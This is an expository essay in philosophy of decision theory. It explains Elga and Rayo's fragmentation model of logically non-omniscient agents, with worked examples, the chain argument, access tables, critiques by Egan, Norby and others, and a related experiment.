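# Elga and Rayo's Fragmentation Model of Agents Who Are Not Logically Omniscient

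## Watson and the unread note: why decision theory needs agents who miss logical truths

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will bring about. The standard version, called Bayesian, describes an agent by how strongly she believes claims and how much she values outcomes. It also treats her as certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have proposed a decision theory for agents who lack this certainty. In their fragmentation model, an agent has several bodies of belief at once, each of which guides her in only some situations.

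Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (*Noûs*, 2021) starts from a case. Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a hard logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. He then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson can answer without looking at the note, but it is plainly rational for him to make the tiny effort of looking.

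Standard decision theory starts with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. It models a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and an agent's credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in those worlds. Her credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: none is negative, her credences in all the worlds add up to 1, and her credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of her credences in each. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by the agent's credence that each will come about. A rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

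Elga and Rayo don't assign numbers to Watson's choice, but a simple example shows the problem. Suppose there are ten candidate answers and the seventh is correct. Survival has a utility of 100, the explosion has a utility of 0, and reaching for the note subtracts 1. An ordinary Watson doesn't know which answer is right and gives each a credence of 0.1. Guessing then has an expected utility of 10, while looking at the note has an expected utility of 99.

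The standard theory cannot represent this Watson. The seventh answer is a truth of logic, so it holds at every possible world and has credence 1. The other nine hold at no world and have credence 0. Answering "seven" immediately therefore has an expected utility of 100, while looking has 99, so Watson ought not to look. If looking reduces his utility by c units, it is the better choice only when his credence in his favourite answer is below 1 − c/100, so with a credence of 1 it is never better, however small c is. Attaching credences to sentences instead of sets of worlds does not help, because the usual axioms for sentences also give every logical truth a credence of 1.

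The decision theory discussed here requires agents to be logically omniscient, which means being certain of every logical truth and believing everything their beliefs entail. In 1967, Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking both discussed the difficulty this creates for decision theory. The problem also arises in computer science. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* mentions the analysis of security systems, which may depend on an adversary being unable to factor a large number. A logically omniscient adversary would already know the factors.

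Elga and Rayo do not need to dispute the objection that only a logically omniscient agent is fully rational, and that Watson ought to be certain of the seventh answer. They ask the objector to grant that looking is also, in some sense, reasonable for someone with Watson's abilities, and they point out that the standard theory does not account for this sense. Similarly, they say, a Bayesian who thinks that some starting credences are irrational can still use a theory of what to do given those credences. Their reply seems right, because on the figures above, a Watson who copied the ideal agent by refusing to look would have a nine in ten chance of setting off the bomb.

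### Incoherent credences

The most direct repair assigns credences to sentences and drops the axioms that require credence 1 in every logical truth. Call such a credence function q. Watson can now have q = 0.1 for each of the ten answers, even though one is a logical truth and nine are contradictions, and looking at the note has the highest expected utility. Elga and Rayo find similar proposals in Hacking's 1967 paper and in later work by Haim Gaifman, Lyle Zynda, Julia Staffel and Sinan Dogramaci. In 1983, Daniel Garber also assigned credences to objects finer-grained than sets of possible worlds.

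The repair accounts well for ignorance and learning. Watson can learn from the note because his credence in the seventh answer has room to rise. He can also accept one sentence while doubting another that is logically equivalent to it, as people do when they have not noticed the equivalence.

Unfortunately, it also allows agents whose mistakes, unlike Watson's, nobody would excuse. For example, someone might understand the word "and" but have credence 0.8 in "it is sunny and windy" and 0.5 in "it is sunny". She will pay 80 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if it is sunny and windy, and she will sell for 50 pence a ticket that obliges her to pay £1 if it is sunny. She loses 30 pence if it is sunny and windy, because the two payouts cancel, and she also loses 30 pence if it is not sunny. If it is sunny but not windy, she loses £1.30. A bookmaker can take her money without a weather forecast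 or any skill in logic.

So we have to require some coherence again. In Elga and Rayo's terms, an agent's credences respect the entailment from A to B when she is at least as confident of B as of A, that is, when q(A) ≤ q(B). A natural proposal is that every rational agent respects the obvious entailments, such as the one from "it is sunny and windy" to "it is sunny", but may fail to respect the others.

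### Impossible worlds

An older tradition still spreads credence over worlds but adds impossible ones. An impossible world is a formal point at which a logical or mathematical falsehood may count as true. In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka argued for admitting worlds that look possible to the agent although logic rules them out, and Francesco Berto and Mark Jago develop the idea at book length in *Impossible Worlds* (2019). On this approach, Watson's credence is divided equally among ten worlds, 0.1 for each, and nine of them are impossible. His credences still add up to 1, and the rule of maximizing expected utility needs no change.

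Halpern and Pucella compare the impossible-worlds approach with three others. One lists the sentences the agent knows. Another counts her as knowing a truth only if she is also aware of it. A third counts her as knowing whatever one of her algorithms answers "yes" to. All four can describe the same states of knowledge if a model may include an agent who considers no world possible. Adding probability rules out such models, because the probability must be assigned to some world. The awareness approach then gives equivalent sentences equal probability even if the agent hasn't noticed the equivalence, whereas impossible worlds allow the probabilities to differ.

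In an example from Halpern and Pucella, Alice does not know whether some number n is prime. She is naturally described as considering two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is not, although one of them is impossible and she cannot tell which. With k numbers in question, she starts with 2^k worlds and discards some as she calculates. This is an attractive way to model both Alice and Watson. If n is in fact prime, an awareness model can instead describe Alice with a single world in which n is prime and she has failed to notice, but this leaves out that she takes seriously the prospect that n is composite.

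Halpern and Pucella show that if any set of sentences can count as a world, the only constraint on the probability of a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to more than 1, because some worlds make both true, or to less than 1, because some make neither true. The model also allows the bettor on sun and wind, since it can include worlds where "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is not. Halpern and Pucella admit that choosing the worlds is often hard, and sketch an approach in which the agent uses a simple test to rule out the clearly impossible ones. Such a test might rule out worlds where 3 is not prime, while leaving open whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is prime.

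### The chain argument

Both repairs now need a way to require respect for all the obvious entailments without requiring respect for any others. Elga and Rayo prove that no single credence function can meet such a requirement, and the proof is short. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be a chain of sentences, each of which obviously entails the next. If q respects every step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). So q also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last. That entailment may be far from obvious, since proofs and calculations reach surprising conclusions by way of obvious steps.

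Suppose Watson is certain of some triviality, and forty obvious steps lead from it to the seventh answer. If he respects all forty, his credence in the seventh answer is 1 and the note is worthless to him again. If his credence in that answer is 0.1, it has fallen by 0.9 over the forty steps, so it must have fallen by at least 0.0225 in at least one of them.

A rule that let credence fall by up to 0.03 at each obvious step would allow Watson's ignorance, but it would also allow someone to be slightly more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is the kind of mistake the requirement was meant to exclude. A more promising objection is that each link in the chain has a single premise, whereas most proofs combine several earlier lines. Combining premises can lower even coherent credences. For example, if two independent claims each have credence 0.9, their conjunction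 has credence 0.81. One can restore the chain by carrying along the conjunction of everything established so far, but these conjunctions soon become unwieldy and the steps between them less obvious. Still, the argument requires only one suitable chain, and a long calculation in which each line rewrites the one above provides it.

Elga and Rayo credit earlier versions of this argument, several of them directed against the use of impossible worlds. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013) proves that every complete but logically impossible world is blatantly impossible. A world is complete if, for every sentence, it makes either that sentence or its negation true. An inconsistency is blatant if one step of elementary reasoning turns it into an outright contradiction. The proof uses a standard fact about propositional logic. A set of sentences is consistent if it contains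 exactly one of each sentence and its negation, and contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. A complete but inconsistent world must break one of these conditions. Either it contains a sentence and its negation, or it contains A, "if A then B" and "not B", or it contains the negation of "if A then B" along with "not A" or B. An agent who can make a single inference will rule out any such world.

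*Granularity problems* (Bjerring and Schwarz 2017) reaches the same conclusion by going through a proof line by line. Take a complete world where some complicated contradiction C is true. Since C is a contradiction, "not C" has a proof, and since the world is complete, every line of that proof is either true or false there. Either a simple tautology is false, or a simple rule has true premises and a false conclusion, or every line is true and so both C and "not C" are true. In each case, the absurdity is too obvious for a competent reasoner to overlook.

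This also explains why the ten-world model of Watson looked so good. Its language has ten sentences, one for each answer, and leaves out the steps that lead to the right answer. Alice's worlds leave out the steps too, since Halpern and Pucella don't say how multiplication works in them. Once the model includes the steps, the agent has to go wrong at one of them.

One reply open to defenders of impossible worlds, which Bjerring himself leaves open, is to allow partial worlds. In a partial world, there are some sentences for which neither the sentence nor its negation is true. Such a world can contain the twentieth line of a proof without containing the twenty-first or its negation, so it contains no blatant contradiction. Bjerring and Schwarz answer that a world was supposed to be a maximally specific way things might be. An agent who is certain that each line is either true or false will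 not regard a world with gaps as maximally specific, and she may still think C possible. Partial worlds do not escape the numerical version of the problem either. If an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to worlds that stop at the twentieth line and 0.1 to worlds that include the twenty-first, her credence is 1 in the twentieth line but only 0.1 in the twenty-first, so she avoids accepting a contradiction but misses an obvious consequence.

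Jago has also appealed to vagueness. On his view, an agent's knowledge stops somewhere along a chain of trivial consequences, but it is never definitely true that she knows one thing and misses a trivial consequence of it. Bjerring and Schwarz grant that this helps with what rational agents know. They doubt that it helps with worlds, because if the agent definitely rules out every trivially inconsistent possibility, no remaining complete world makes a complicated contradiction true. In *A Granular Synthesis*, Jago argues for taking seriously an account of content between the possible-worlds and impossible-worlds views. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper develop a different solution, based on how beliefs change as the agent reasons.

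Even if one of these replies succeeds, there is a further problem. In possible-worlds semantics, "A and B" is true at a world just when A and B are both true there. That rule must be dropped if impossible worlds are to separate equivalent sentences. Bjerring and Schwarz consider the obvious replacement, on which "A and B" is true at a world when the world contains that sentence, and they note that the new rule would be equally correct if "and" meant "or". Credences raise another problem. Elliott (2019) argues in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* that most of the propositions one can build out of possible and impossible worlds are in an important sense inexpressible. Bjerring and Schwarz give the example of a set containing all the worlds where 2 + 2 = 4 and a few where 2 + 2 = 5. It is hard to say what believing that proposition would amount to.

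### The piano key

In an appendix, Elga and Rayo raise another difficulty, which is how an agent with incoherent credences is supposed to choose at all. Suppose she must press a piano key with her left hand, and one of her options is to use the ring finger. The theorist could describe that option as "use second finger from left" or as "use fourth finger from right". The agent may not realize that both descriptions pick out the same movement, so she may not value them equally.

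The formal setting, which Elga and Rayo take from Robert Williams, spreads credence over assignments of truth and falsity to sentences, including assignments that no possible world matches. The value of a sentence is the average value of the assignments that make it true, weighted by credence. Suppose the agent has credence 0.4 that both descriptions are true of what she will do, 0.1 that only "second from left" is, and 0.1 that only "fourth from right" is. Let these three cases be worth 10, 0 and 20 to her. Then

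V("second from left") = (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8,

V("fourth from right") = (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 20) / 0.5 = 12.

If using the middle finger is worth 10, whether she should use her ring finger depends on which of the two descriptions we use. The theorist needs a reason for choosing one sentence over the other to represent the option.

Learning raises the same question. Someone who steps outside into sun and wind could update on "sunny and windy" or on "windy and sunny", and incoherent credences may respond differently to each. Elga and Rayo claim only that a decision theory built on incoherent credences must answer these questions. Coherent credences over sets of possible worlds avoid the problem, because descriptions of a movement that are true at the same worlds express the same proposition.

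One could say that the right sentence is whichever one the agent has in mind. That is sensible, but it makes what she attends to part of the theory of choice, and neither repair currently includes an account of attention.

Watson's case requires a model of agents who are logically competent but not logically omniscient. A competent agent respects the obvious entailments among the sentences she is attending to, but may still miss what follows from a long series of them. The chain argument shows that a single credence function cannot model such an agent by respecting every obvious entailment at once. Elga and Rayo therefore drop the assumption that an agent has only one credence function.

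## The crossword solver and Frege: how one mind can hold several sets of beliefs

Two people are trying to complete an English word in a crossword:

_ _ _ _ M T

In an example from Elga and Rayo, two people are trying to complete a crossword answer that ends in "mt". Both know that "dreamt" is an English word and how to spell it, but only one of them fills in D, R, E and A. The other leaves the squares empty. She would spell "dreamt" correctly in an essay, and she would say yes if someone asked her whether it is an English word ending in "mt", but she can't use what she knows to fill in the blanks.

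Let D be the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T. No single credence in D describes the solver, because a high one explains her essay but not the empty squares, and a low one does the reverse. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, suggest that human memory is often like a phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which have the same entries in a different order. Similarly, Jack cannot name his neighbour in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H.

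### Fragments of belief

The idea of separate bodies of belief comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis describes his own former beliefs about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each claim but never their conjunction. According to Lewis, his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment included the claim about the street, another included the claim about the railway, and both included the claim that the two were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast-southwest. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker argued that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which shows in different kinds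 of situations. He used this idea to explain failures of logical omniscience.

Incoherent credences or impossible worlds would also allow Lewis to believe all three claims. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) objects that Lewis did not act like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible geometry, and that it is hard to say how such a person would act. Egan imagines him pointing north at right angles to Nassau Street when walking along it, and along the tracks when on the train. Each habit fits a consistent map of the town. This objection to a single inconsistent body of belief seems strong, and it does not depend on the chain argument.

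A list of someone's fragments is still not enough to predict what she will do. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but who helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. Another witness does the reverse. The two witnesses have the same two pictures of the criminal and differ only in when they use each one.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo use an access table to represent an agent. Each row pairs a choice condition c with a coherent credence function P_c, defined over sets of possible worlds. A choice condition is a type of situation in which the agent chooses. It includes which sentences she is attending to, called the salient sentences. Here is part of the struggling solver's table, with invented numbers.

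| Choice condition | Credence that some English word fits |
|---|---|
| Working on the crossword, "dreamt" salient | 0.95 |
| Working on the crossword, "dreamt" not salient | 0.1 |

Under their Fragmented Choice Rule, an agent in choice condition c should maximize expected utility relative to P_c. Suppose a friend offers the solver a bet in which she wins £10 if some English word fits the pattern and loses £5 if none does. Before "dreamt" comes to mind, the bet is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −£3.50 to her, so she should refuse. Once it comes to mind, the bet is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = £9.25, so she should accept. If an agent's table has only one row, the rule is the same as the standard one.

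The rows correspond to choice conditions, whereas the models of Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek make belief relative to questions. A choice condition can include a question, but it can also include the action the agent is about to perform. Elga and Rayo mention a patient with brain damage, known as D.F., who could not describe the angle of a slot but could post a card through it without error. Both tasks involve the same question of how the slot is oriented, but she had access to the answer only when posting the card.

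The rule assesses what an agent does with the information she can access, but not whether she should have accessed more. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, Egan (2021) gives the example of working on his comments when he has promised to collect his children from school. If the promise doesn't come to mind, continuing to work maximizes expected utility relative to his current row. Something is clearly wrong with his choice, and a complete theory of rational action would also need an account of what people ought to remember.

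### How a coherent row can miss an entailment

Since each row is coherent, it is not obvious how a row could describe someone who misses an entailment. Elga and Rayo follow Stalnaker in appealing to possible worlds where people use logical words differently. For example, in one possible world people use "and" the way we use "or". If it is windy but not sunny there, the sentence "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is false.

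Suppose an agent gives credence 0.3 to worlds where it is sunny and windy and the words work normally. She gives 0.2 to worlds where it is windy but not sunny and "and" works like "or", and 0.5 to worlds where it is neither sunny nor windy. Her credence that "it is sunny and windy" is true is 0.5, but her credence that "it is sunny" is true is only 0.3. She breaks no axiom of probability. Modeling her also doesn't require impossible worlds, because it is sunny at every one of these worlds where it is sunny and windy. She lacks logical information, which is information about how logical words work in particular sentences.

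Nobody who understands "and" would make this mistake while thinking about such short sentences. A logically competent agent therefore needs the information that "it is sunny and windy" is true only if "it is sunny" is true, but she needs access to it only when she is attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy". This is meant to let the model avoid the chain argument. If forty obvious steps lead to Watson's answer, the information about each step can be in some row of his table without any one row containing the information about all forty. Bjerring and Tang have objected that even a single row can contain too much logical information for an ordinary reasoner.

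### Frege before Russell's letter

In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that Frege's system for the foundations of mathematics was inconsistent. Frege believed that every concept has an extension, the collection of things that fall under it. One such concept is that of an extension that does not belong to itself. If the extension of this concept belongs to itself, then it does not, and if it does not, then it does.

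Frege invented the system and introduced its vocabulary, so he surely understood it, yet he missed the contradiction. Elga and Rayo treat logical competence as a feature of an agent's whole access table. On their account, Frege was competent because every obvious inference in his system was represented somewhere in his table, but he was not omniscient because no single row represented them all. In particular, he could access the information that his Basic Law V leads to Russell's contradiction only when Russell's instance of the law was salient.

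Elga and Rayo argue that a low credence on one row does not make someone unconfident. The crossword solver has a low credence in D while she stares at the blanks, but she is still confident that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling. This is their reply to the possible objection that the account gives many of Frege's rows a low credence in simple claims about his own system, although he was plainly confident of them.

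A harder objection is that the account turns Frege's mistake into a mistake about language. Frege was wrong about extensions, not just about the word "extension". There is no possible world where every concept has an extension, so every row of Frege's table gives that claim credence 0, and it seems to follow that he never believed it.

Elga and Rayo reject two simple accounts of when an agent has a belief. On the first, a high credence on some row of her table is enough for confidence, so the solver would be confident of both D and its negation. The second requires a high credence on every row, so she would not be confident of D. They propose instead that it is appropriate to ascribe a set of beliefs, desires and other attitudes to someone if and only if those attitudes predict behaviour sufficiently similar to what her table predicts, given her values.

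A person who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to look there when she wants one, offer some to a thirsty guest, and say "there's beer in my fridge". Frege's belief about extensions showed mostly in what he said and the inferences he was prepared to make. His table can predict both, because its rows can give high credence to the truth of the sentence "every concept has an extension". Elga and Rayo add that a belief can show in speech without being about speech, just as the belief about beer is not about the word "beer".

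This reply lets Elga and Rayo ascribe the right belief to Frege, but it makes the table less informative about mathematical beliefs. A row about the weather gives the agent's credence in the claim itself, whereas a row about mathematics gives only her credence that a sentence is true, and we have to infer her belief about extensions or numbers from her behaviour. The phrase "sufficiently similar" is also vague, and Elga and Rayo admit that the relation between beliefs and tables is too messy for any simple principle.

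### A precise requirement of competence

Elga and Rayo state their requirement exactly for the words "not", "or" and "and". The obviousness function O gives, for each choice condition c, the set O_c of worlds compatible with the logical information that is obvious to the agent in c. She is certain of this information there, so P_c(O_c) = 1. The function is locally Boolean if, for every choice condition c, the following hold at every world in O_c for all sentences A and B that are salient in c:

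- B0: ⊤ is true, where ⊤ is a sentence that is true as a matter of logic.
- B1: "not A" is true exactly when A is not true.
- B2: "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true.
- B3: "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true.

Elga and Rayo's requirement, Connectives, is that anyone who understands these words should have a locally Boolean obviousness function. Suppose only "it is sunny" and "it is windy and rainy" are salient. The step from "it is sunny, and it is windy and rainy" to "it is windy and rainy" counts as obvious, but the step from "it is windy and rainy" to "it is rainy" does not, because the agent is not attending to "it is rainy" separately. Elga and Rayo compare this to attending to a forest without attending to each of its trees, though they grant that the example is not very realistic with sentences this short.

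They also prove that Connectives corresponds to a limited version of the probability axioms for sentences. Write P_c[A] for the agent's credence in c that the sentence A is true. Her credence function P_c is locally sententially coherent if it satisfies these conditions for all A and B that are salient in c:

- S0: P_c[⊤] = 1.
- S1: P_c[not A] = 1 − P_c[A].
- S2: P_c[A or B] = P_c[A] + P_c[B] − P_c[A and B].
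- S3: P_c[X] ≤ P_c[B], where X is "A and B" or "B and A".

If the conditions held for all sentences, and S3 held whenever X entailed B, the conditions would be equivalent to the standard axioms and the agent would be logically omniscient. An access table is consistent with O when P_c(O_c) = 1 in every row. The theorem is that O is locally Boolean if and only if every access table consistent with O is locally sententially coherent in every row.

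A locally Boolean O guarantees coherence in every row c. All of the agent's credence in that row lies within O_c, so we can ignore other worlds. By B2, the worlds where "A or B" is true are the worlds where A is true together with the worlds where B is true. The probability of this combined set is P_c[A] + P_c[B] minus the probability of the overlap, and by B3 the overlap is the set of worlds where "A and B" is true. This gives S2. B3 also gives S3, because every world where "A and B" is true is a world where B is true. S0 and S1 follow from B0 and B1 in the same way.

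In the other direction, suppose that O_c includes a world where "A and B" is true but A is false. Some table consistent with O gives that world a credence of at least 0.99, so on that table P_c["A and B"] is at least 0.99 and P_c[A] is at most 0.01, which violates S3. Similar arguments cover the other ways a world can break the rules.

Connectives is much weaker than logical omniscience but still demanding, as Sinan Dogramaci showed Elga and Rayo with an example from poker. A player is waiting for a card from a shuffled deck, and the only salient sentences are "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". Her credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart, and 1/52 for the ace of hearts. S2 requires her credence in "the card is an ace or a heart" to be 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. If she forgets to subtract the ace of hearts and gets 17/52, she violates Connectives, though few of us would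 call her irrational.

Elga and Rayo accept the point. They regard Connectives as part of a toy model and say that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would probably be too messy to describe concisely in mathematical terms. In his comments, Egan says that everyone he knows would fail their test, including some sophisticated logicians, and suggests that we may want a measure that comes in degrees. That seems sensible, because an error of 1/52 about a card is minor compared with being far more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

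### Do access tables explain anything?

A more basic worry is that an access table only redescribes what an agent does. Norby raises this objection to fragmentation in general in *Against fragmentation* (2014). He points out that small cues affect which memories we retrieve. You might recall the capital of Oregon only if you see the letters "Sal". Such cues can bring back one memory but not another even when both belong to the same memory system, so fragments are unlikely to match real divisions in the mind.

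According to the theory, if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. Norby argues that if fragments are only a modelling device, this apparent law is trivial, because calling a fragment active just means that it guides your behaviour. Psychologists could discover when particular beliefs become active, but those discoveries would then explain your behaviour without any need for fragments.

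A weaker law, that believers act on their beliefs in some circumstances, does not distinguish belief from mere acceptance. For example, you might go along with a friend's talk of "the man with the gold tooth" when you know the tooth is not gold. Elga and Rayo's account of belief helps distinguish the two, because it requires a good match with the behaviour typical of a belief, and playing along in one conversation is far from a good match.

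Egan adds that a theorist can always find some pairing of choice conditions and credences that fits whatever an agent does, and in his chapter he calls the problem of limiting this freedom open and urgent. Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions in a good table should be fine-grained enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse-grained enough to describe them systematically. They do not require rows to match parts of the mind, just as standard decision theory leaves open how the brain stores credences. So creatures with very different minds can have the same information.

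The reply answers the simplest version of the charge. The witness's table has two rows, and we can use it to make predictions about line-ups and sketches that nobody has tried yet, which we couldn't do if it had a separate row for every occasion.

But the theory relies heavily on this reply, as we can see from the bettor on sun and wind, who buys at 80 pence and sells at 50. Suppose we put buying and selling on separate rows. Her credences might be 0.85 in sun and 0.8 in sun and wind on the buying row, and 0.45 and 0.4 on the selling row. Each row satisfies S3, so Connectives permits both, and the bookmaker still takes her money. To criticize her, we have to insist that buying and selling belong to the same choice condition. That is surely the natural way to divide things up, but the formal theory doesn't require it. Until Elga and Rayo say more about how to balance their two requirements,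 the theory's verdicts will partly depend on the theorist's judgment.

### An experiment on inconsistent beliefs

Sommer and Lombrozo's *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025) offers some evidence about how access affects consistency, from two experiments at Princeton. In the first, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Some participants answered in that order, and others in the reverse order, which brought the relevant facts to mind before the question about whales' hair.

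In the original order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question did not count as inconsistent. The participants then saw all three of their answers together and could revise them. In the original order 23% did so, compared with 10.7% in the reverse order, and people with inconsistent answers were more likely to revise. Of the 83 people who revised their answers, about 70% changed one responsible for an inconsistency.

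Some of them may have changed their interpretation of a question. To check, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 274 new participants one set of questions like those about whales and one ambiguous set. For example, people may say that all ducks lay eggs because they are thinking of species, and then say that male ducks do not. Among participants with inconsistent answers, 42% blamed the inconsistency on their answers when the questions were ordinary, but only 8% did so when they were ambiguous. By the strictest standard, 8% of the participants had inconsistent beliefs, meaning that they gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them, and blamed the answers rather than the questions.

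These results support the claim that people can have inconsistent beliefs at the same time, and that what they have just been thinking about affects whether they notice. An access table can easily represent this. But Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains their results. They suggest that people check for consistency only among the beliefs they can access at the time, so inconsistency needs no special explanation. If fragments correspond to topics, all three questions about whales should belong to one fragment, but if every statement has its own fragment, fragments explain nothing.

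Elga and Rayo can reply that their rows correspond to choice conditions, not topics, and that the order of the questions changes which sentences are salient. But this reply brings back the problem of how finely to divide the conditions. The experiment also recorded answers rather than credences or bets, so it does not test the Fragmented Choice Rule.

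## The bet on a complicated sentence: how limited people and machines think a problem through

Connectives says which entailments a competent agent respects at a given moment, but people can also stop and think. Elga and Rayo model this with a second case. One of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true:

((S&¬W)∨S)&(¬(W&S)&((S&W)∨W)).

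Here S means "it is sunny", W means "it is windy", and the symbols ¬, & and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The whole sentence, which we'll call M, is a contradiction, because its first half is true only if it is sunny, and its second half is true only if it is windy and not sunny. Watson can work this out, but we wouldn't expect him to see it at a glance.

### Fragmented Inference

When an agent conditionalizes on some information, she sets her credence in every world the information rules out to 0 and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Under Elga and Rayo's rule for thinking, Fragmented Inference, whenever an agent meets a new choice condition c, she conditionalizes every row of her access table on O_c, the logical information that is obvious to her in c. In symbols, P_d(·) becomes P_d(·|O_c) for every row d. The information builds up as Watson attends to one part of M after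 another.

Elga and Rayo supply simple starting credences, which treat every sentence, however complex, as if its own fair coin toss decided whether it was true. Watson first attends only to M as a whole. The information obvious to him then concerns "not M", "M or M" and "M and M", and none of it bears on whether M is true, so his credence in M is 1/2. When he attends to the two halves, he learns that M is true exactly when both are, and his credence falls to 1/4. Here is one way he could continue.

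| Watson attends to | M is now true only if | Credence in M | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| M as a whole | M is true | 1/2 | £45 |
| The two halves of M | both halves are true | 1/4 | £20 |
| ¬(W&S) and (S&W)∨W | both of these and the first half are true | 1/8 | £7.50 |
| S&¬W and S | at least one of these is true, and so are ¬(W&S) and (S&W)∨W | 3/16 | £13.75 |
| S and ¬W | S, ¬(W&S) and (S&W)∨W are true | 1/8 | £7.50 |
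| W&S, S&W and W | S is true, W&S is false, and S&W or W is true | 3/16 | £13.75 |
| S and W | S and W are true, but not both | 0 | −£5 |

Elga and Rayo give only a lower bound for Watson's initial credence. In their proof, they overlook that O_c also restricts compounds of the salient sentences, but the direct calculation supports their point that Watson can satisfy Connectives and still be far from certain that M is false.

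Watson's credence in M rises from 1/8 to 3/16 when he notices that the first half is an "or" sentence, since only one of its two parts has to be true. The bet is worth taking whenever his credence in M is above 1/20, which it is at every stage except the last. If he runs out of time after the sixth stage, he should accept a bet that he is sure to lose. This seems right for someone who has done some honest thinking but hasn't yet found the contradiction.

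### Thinking as a choice

Watson can think before he accepts or declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat attending to part of a sentence as another option, which is rational if it maximizes expected utility relative to his current row. He could attend to a part of M that he hasn't considered yet, return to one he has, or think about a happy childhood memory. If he thinks that only the new part is likely to be informative, and he cares enough about the money, he should attend to it.

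At credence 1/2, accepting the bet now is worth 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45. If Watson could first find out whether M is true, he would accept only if it was, and the bet would be worth 0.5 × £95 = £47.50 to him. Thinking is worthwhile, then, if it costs him less than £2.50. At credence 1/4 the same calculation gives a gain of £3.75, because he is more likely to save his £5. So if finishing the problem would take £3 worth of effort, Watson shouldn't start, but if he had already reached the second stage, he should carry on.

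One of the two assumptions behind these calculations is that Watson values a whole train of thought rather than each step separately. Attending to the two halves of M would leave him with a credence of 1/4, and he would still accept the bet, so this step is worth nothing to him unless he expects to take others.

The other assumption is that Watson thinks he has an even chance of discovering that M is true. But each row is coherent, so his credence in M, conditional on all the information in the table above, is already 0. If he knew he would receive exactly this information, he would expect to decline the bet, and from his present point of view he would be giving up £45. Thinking can therefore appeal to him only if he is uncertain what it will reveal. Elga and Rayo allow for this uncertainty when they suppose that Watson expects insights from a fresh formula, but they don't explain where these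 expectations come from.

Working out whether to think about M also threatens a regress, because it takes some thought, and so does working out whether that thought is worthwhile. The economist Barton Lipman captured the problem in the title of his 1991 paper, *How to Decide How to Decide How to ...* Elga and Rayo accept that at some point an agent has to pick an option without weighing the costs and benefits of deliberating about it. They also say that the theorist ascribes the access table to Watson from the outside, so Watson doesn't have to multiply any probabilities and utilities. This lets the theorist assess his choice without starting the regress, but it doesn't help Watson decide.

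### How far an insight spreads

Egan objects that Fragmented Inference is far too demanding because it updates every row at once. He argues that updating only Watson's current row is enough to explain how Watson avoids the bet. He would prefer either to drop the requirement to update the other rows or to assess people by degree, rating them higher the more rows their insights reach.

Egan's suggestion needs a small amendment because Watson's choice condition changes whenever his attention moves, so what he learns has to reach at least the rows he uses later in the same train of thought. But universal updating gives wrong results. Suppose that each morning Watson checks one of the forty obvious steps in solving Moriarty's original logic problem, without putting them together. By the fortieth morning, every row of his table contains all forty pieces of information, so he is certain of the answer.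 A real person could remember every step and still have no idea what they jointly imply.

Elga and Rayo describe the rule as a toy model and say that a more general version would probably not update every row. They also restrict the rule to agents who never forget and assume that no row gives O_c a credence of 0, since nobody can conditionalize on information she has completely ruled out.

### An alternative without fragments

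Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (2020), give the agent a single credence function and constrain how it can change over time. They spread her credence over possible and impossible worlds, and allow the impossible ones to violate logic in any way. Her competence consists in what she can work out. They say that A n-entails B if one can derive B from A in at most n applications of inference rules from a fixed list, where n represents her cognitive resources.

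Their first theorem is that if A n-entails B and an agent has credence x in A, then some reasoning of at most n steps would give her a credence of at least x in B. For example, the bettor on sun and wind can raise her credence in "it is sunny" from 0.5 to 0.8 in one step. Their second theorem is that an agent can become certain of any tautology she can prove in n steps. The chain argument is not a problem here, because someone who can manage five steps can take any five of the forty without being able to get from the first line to the last.

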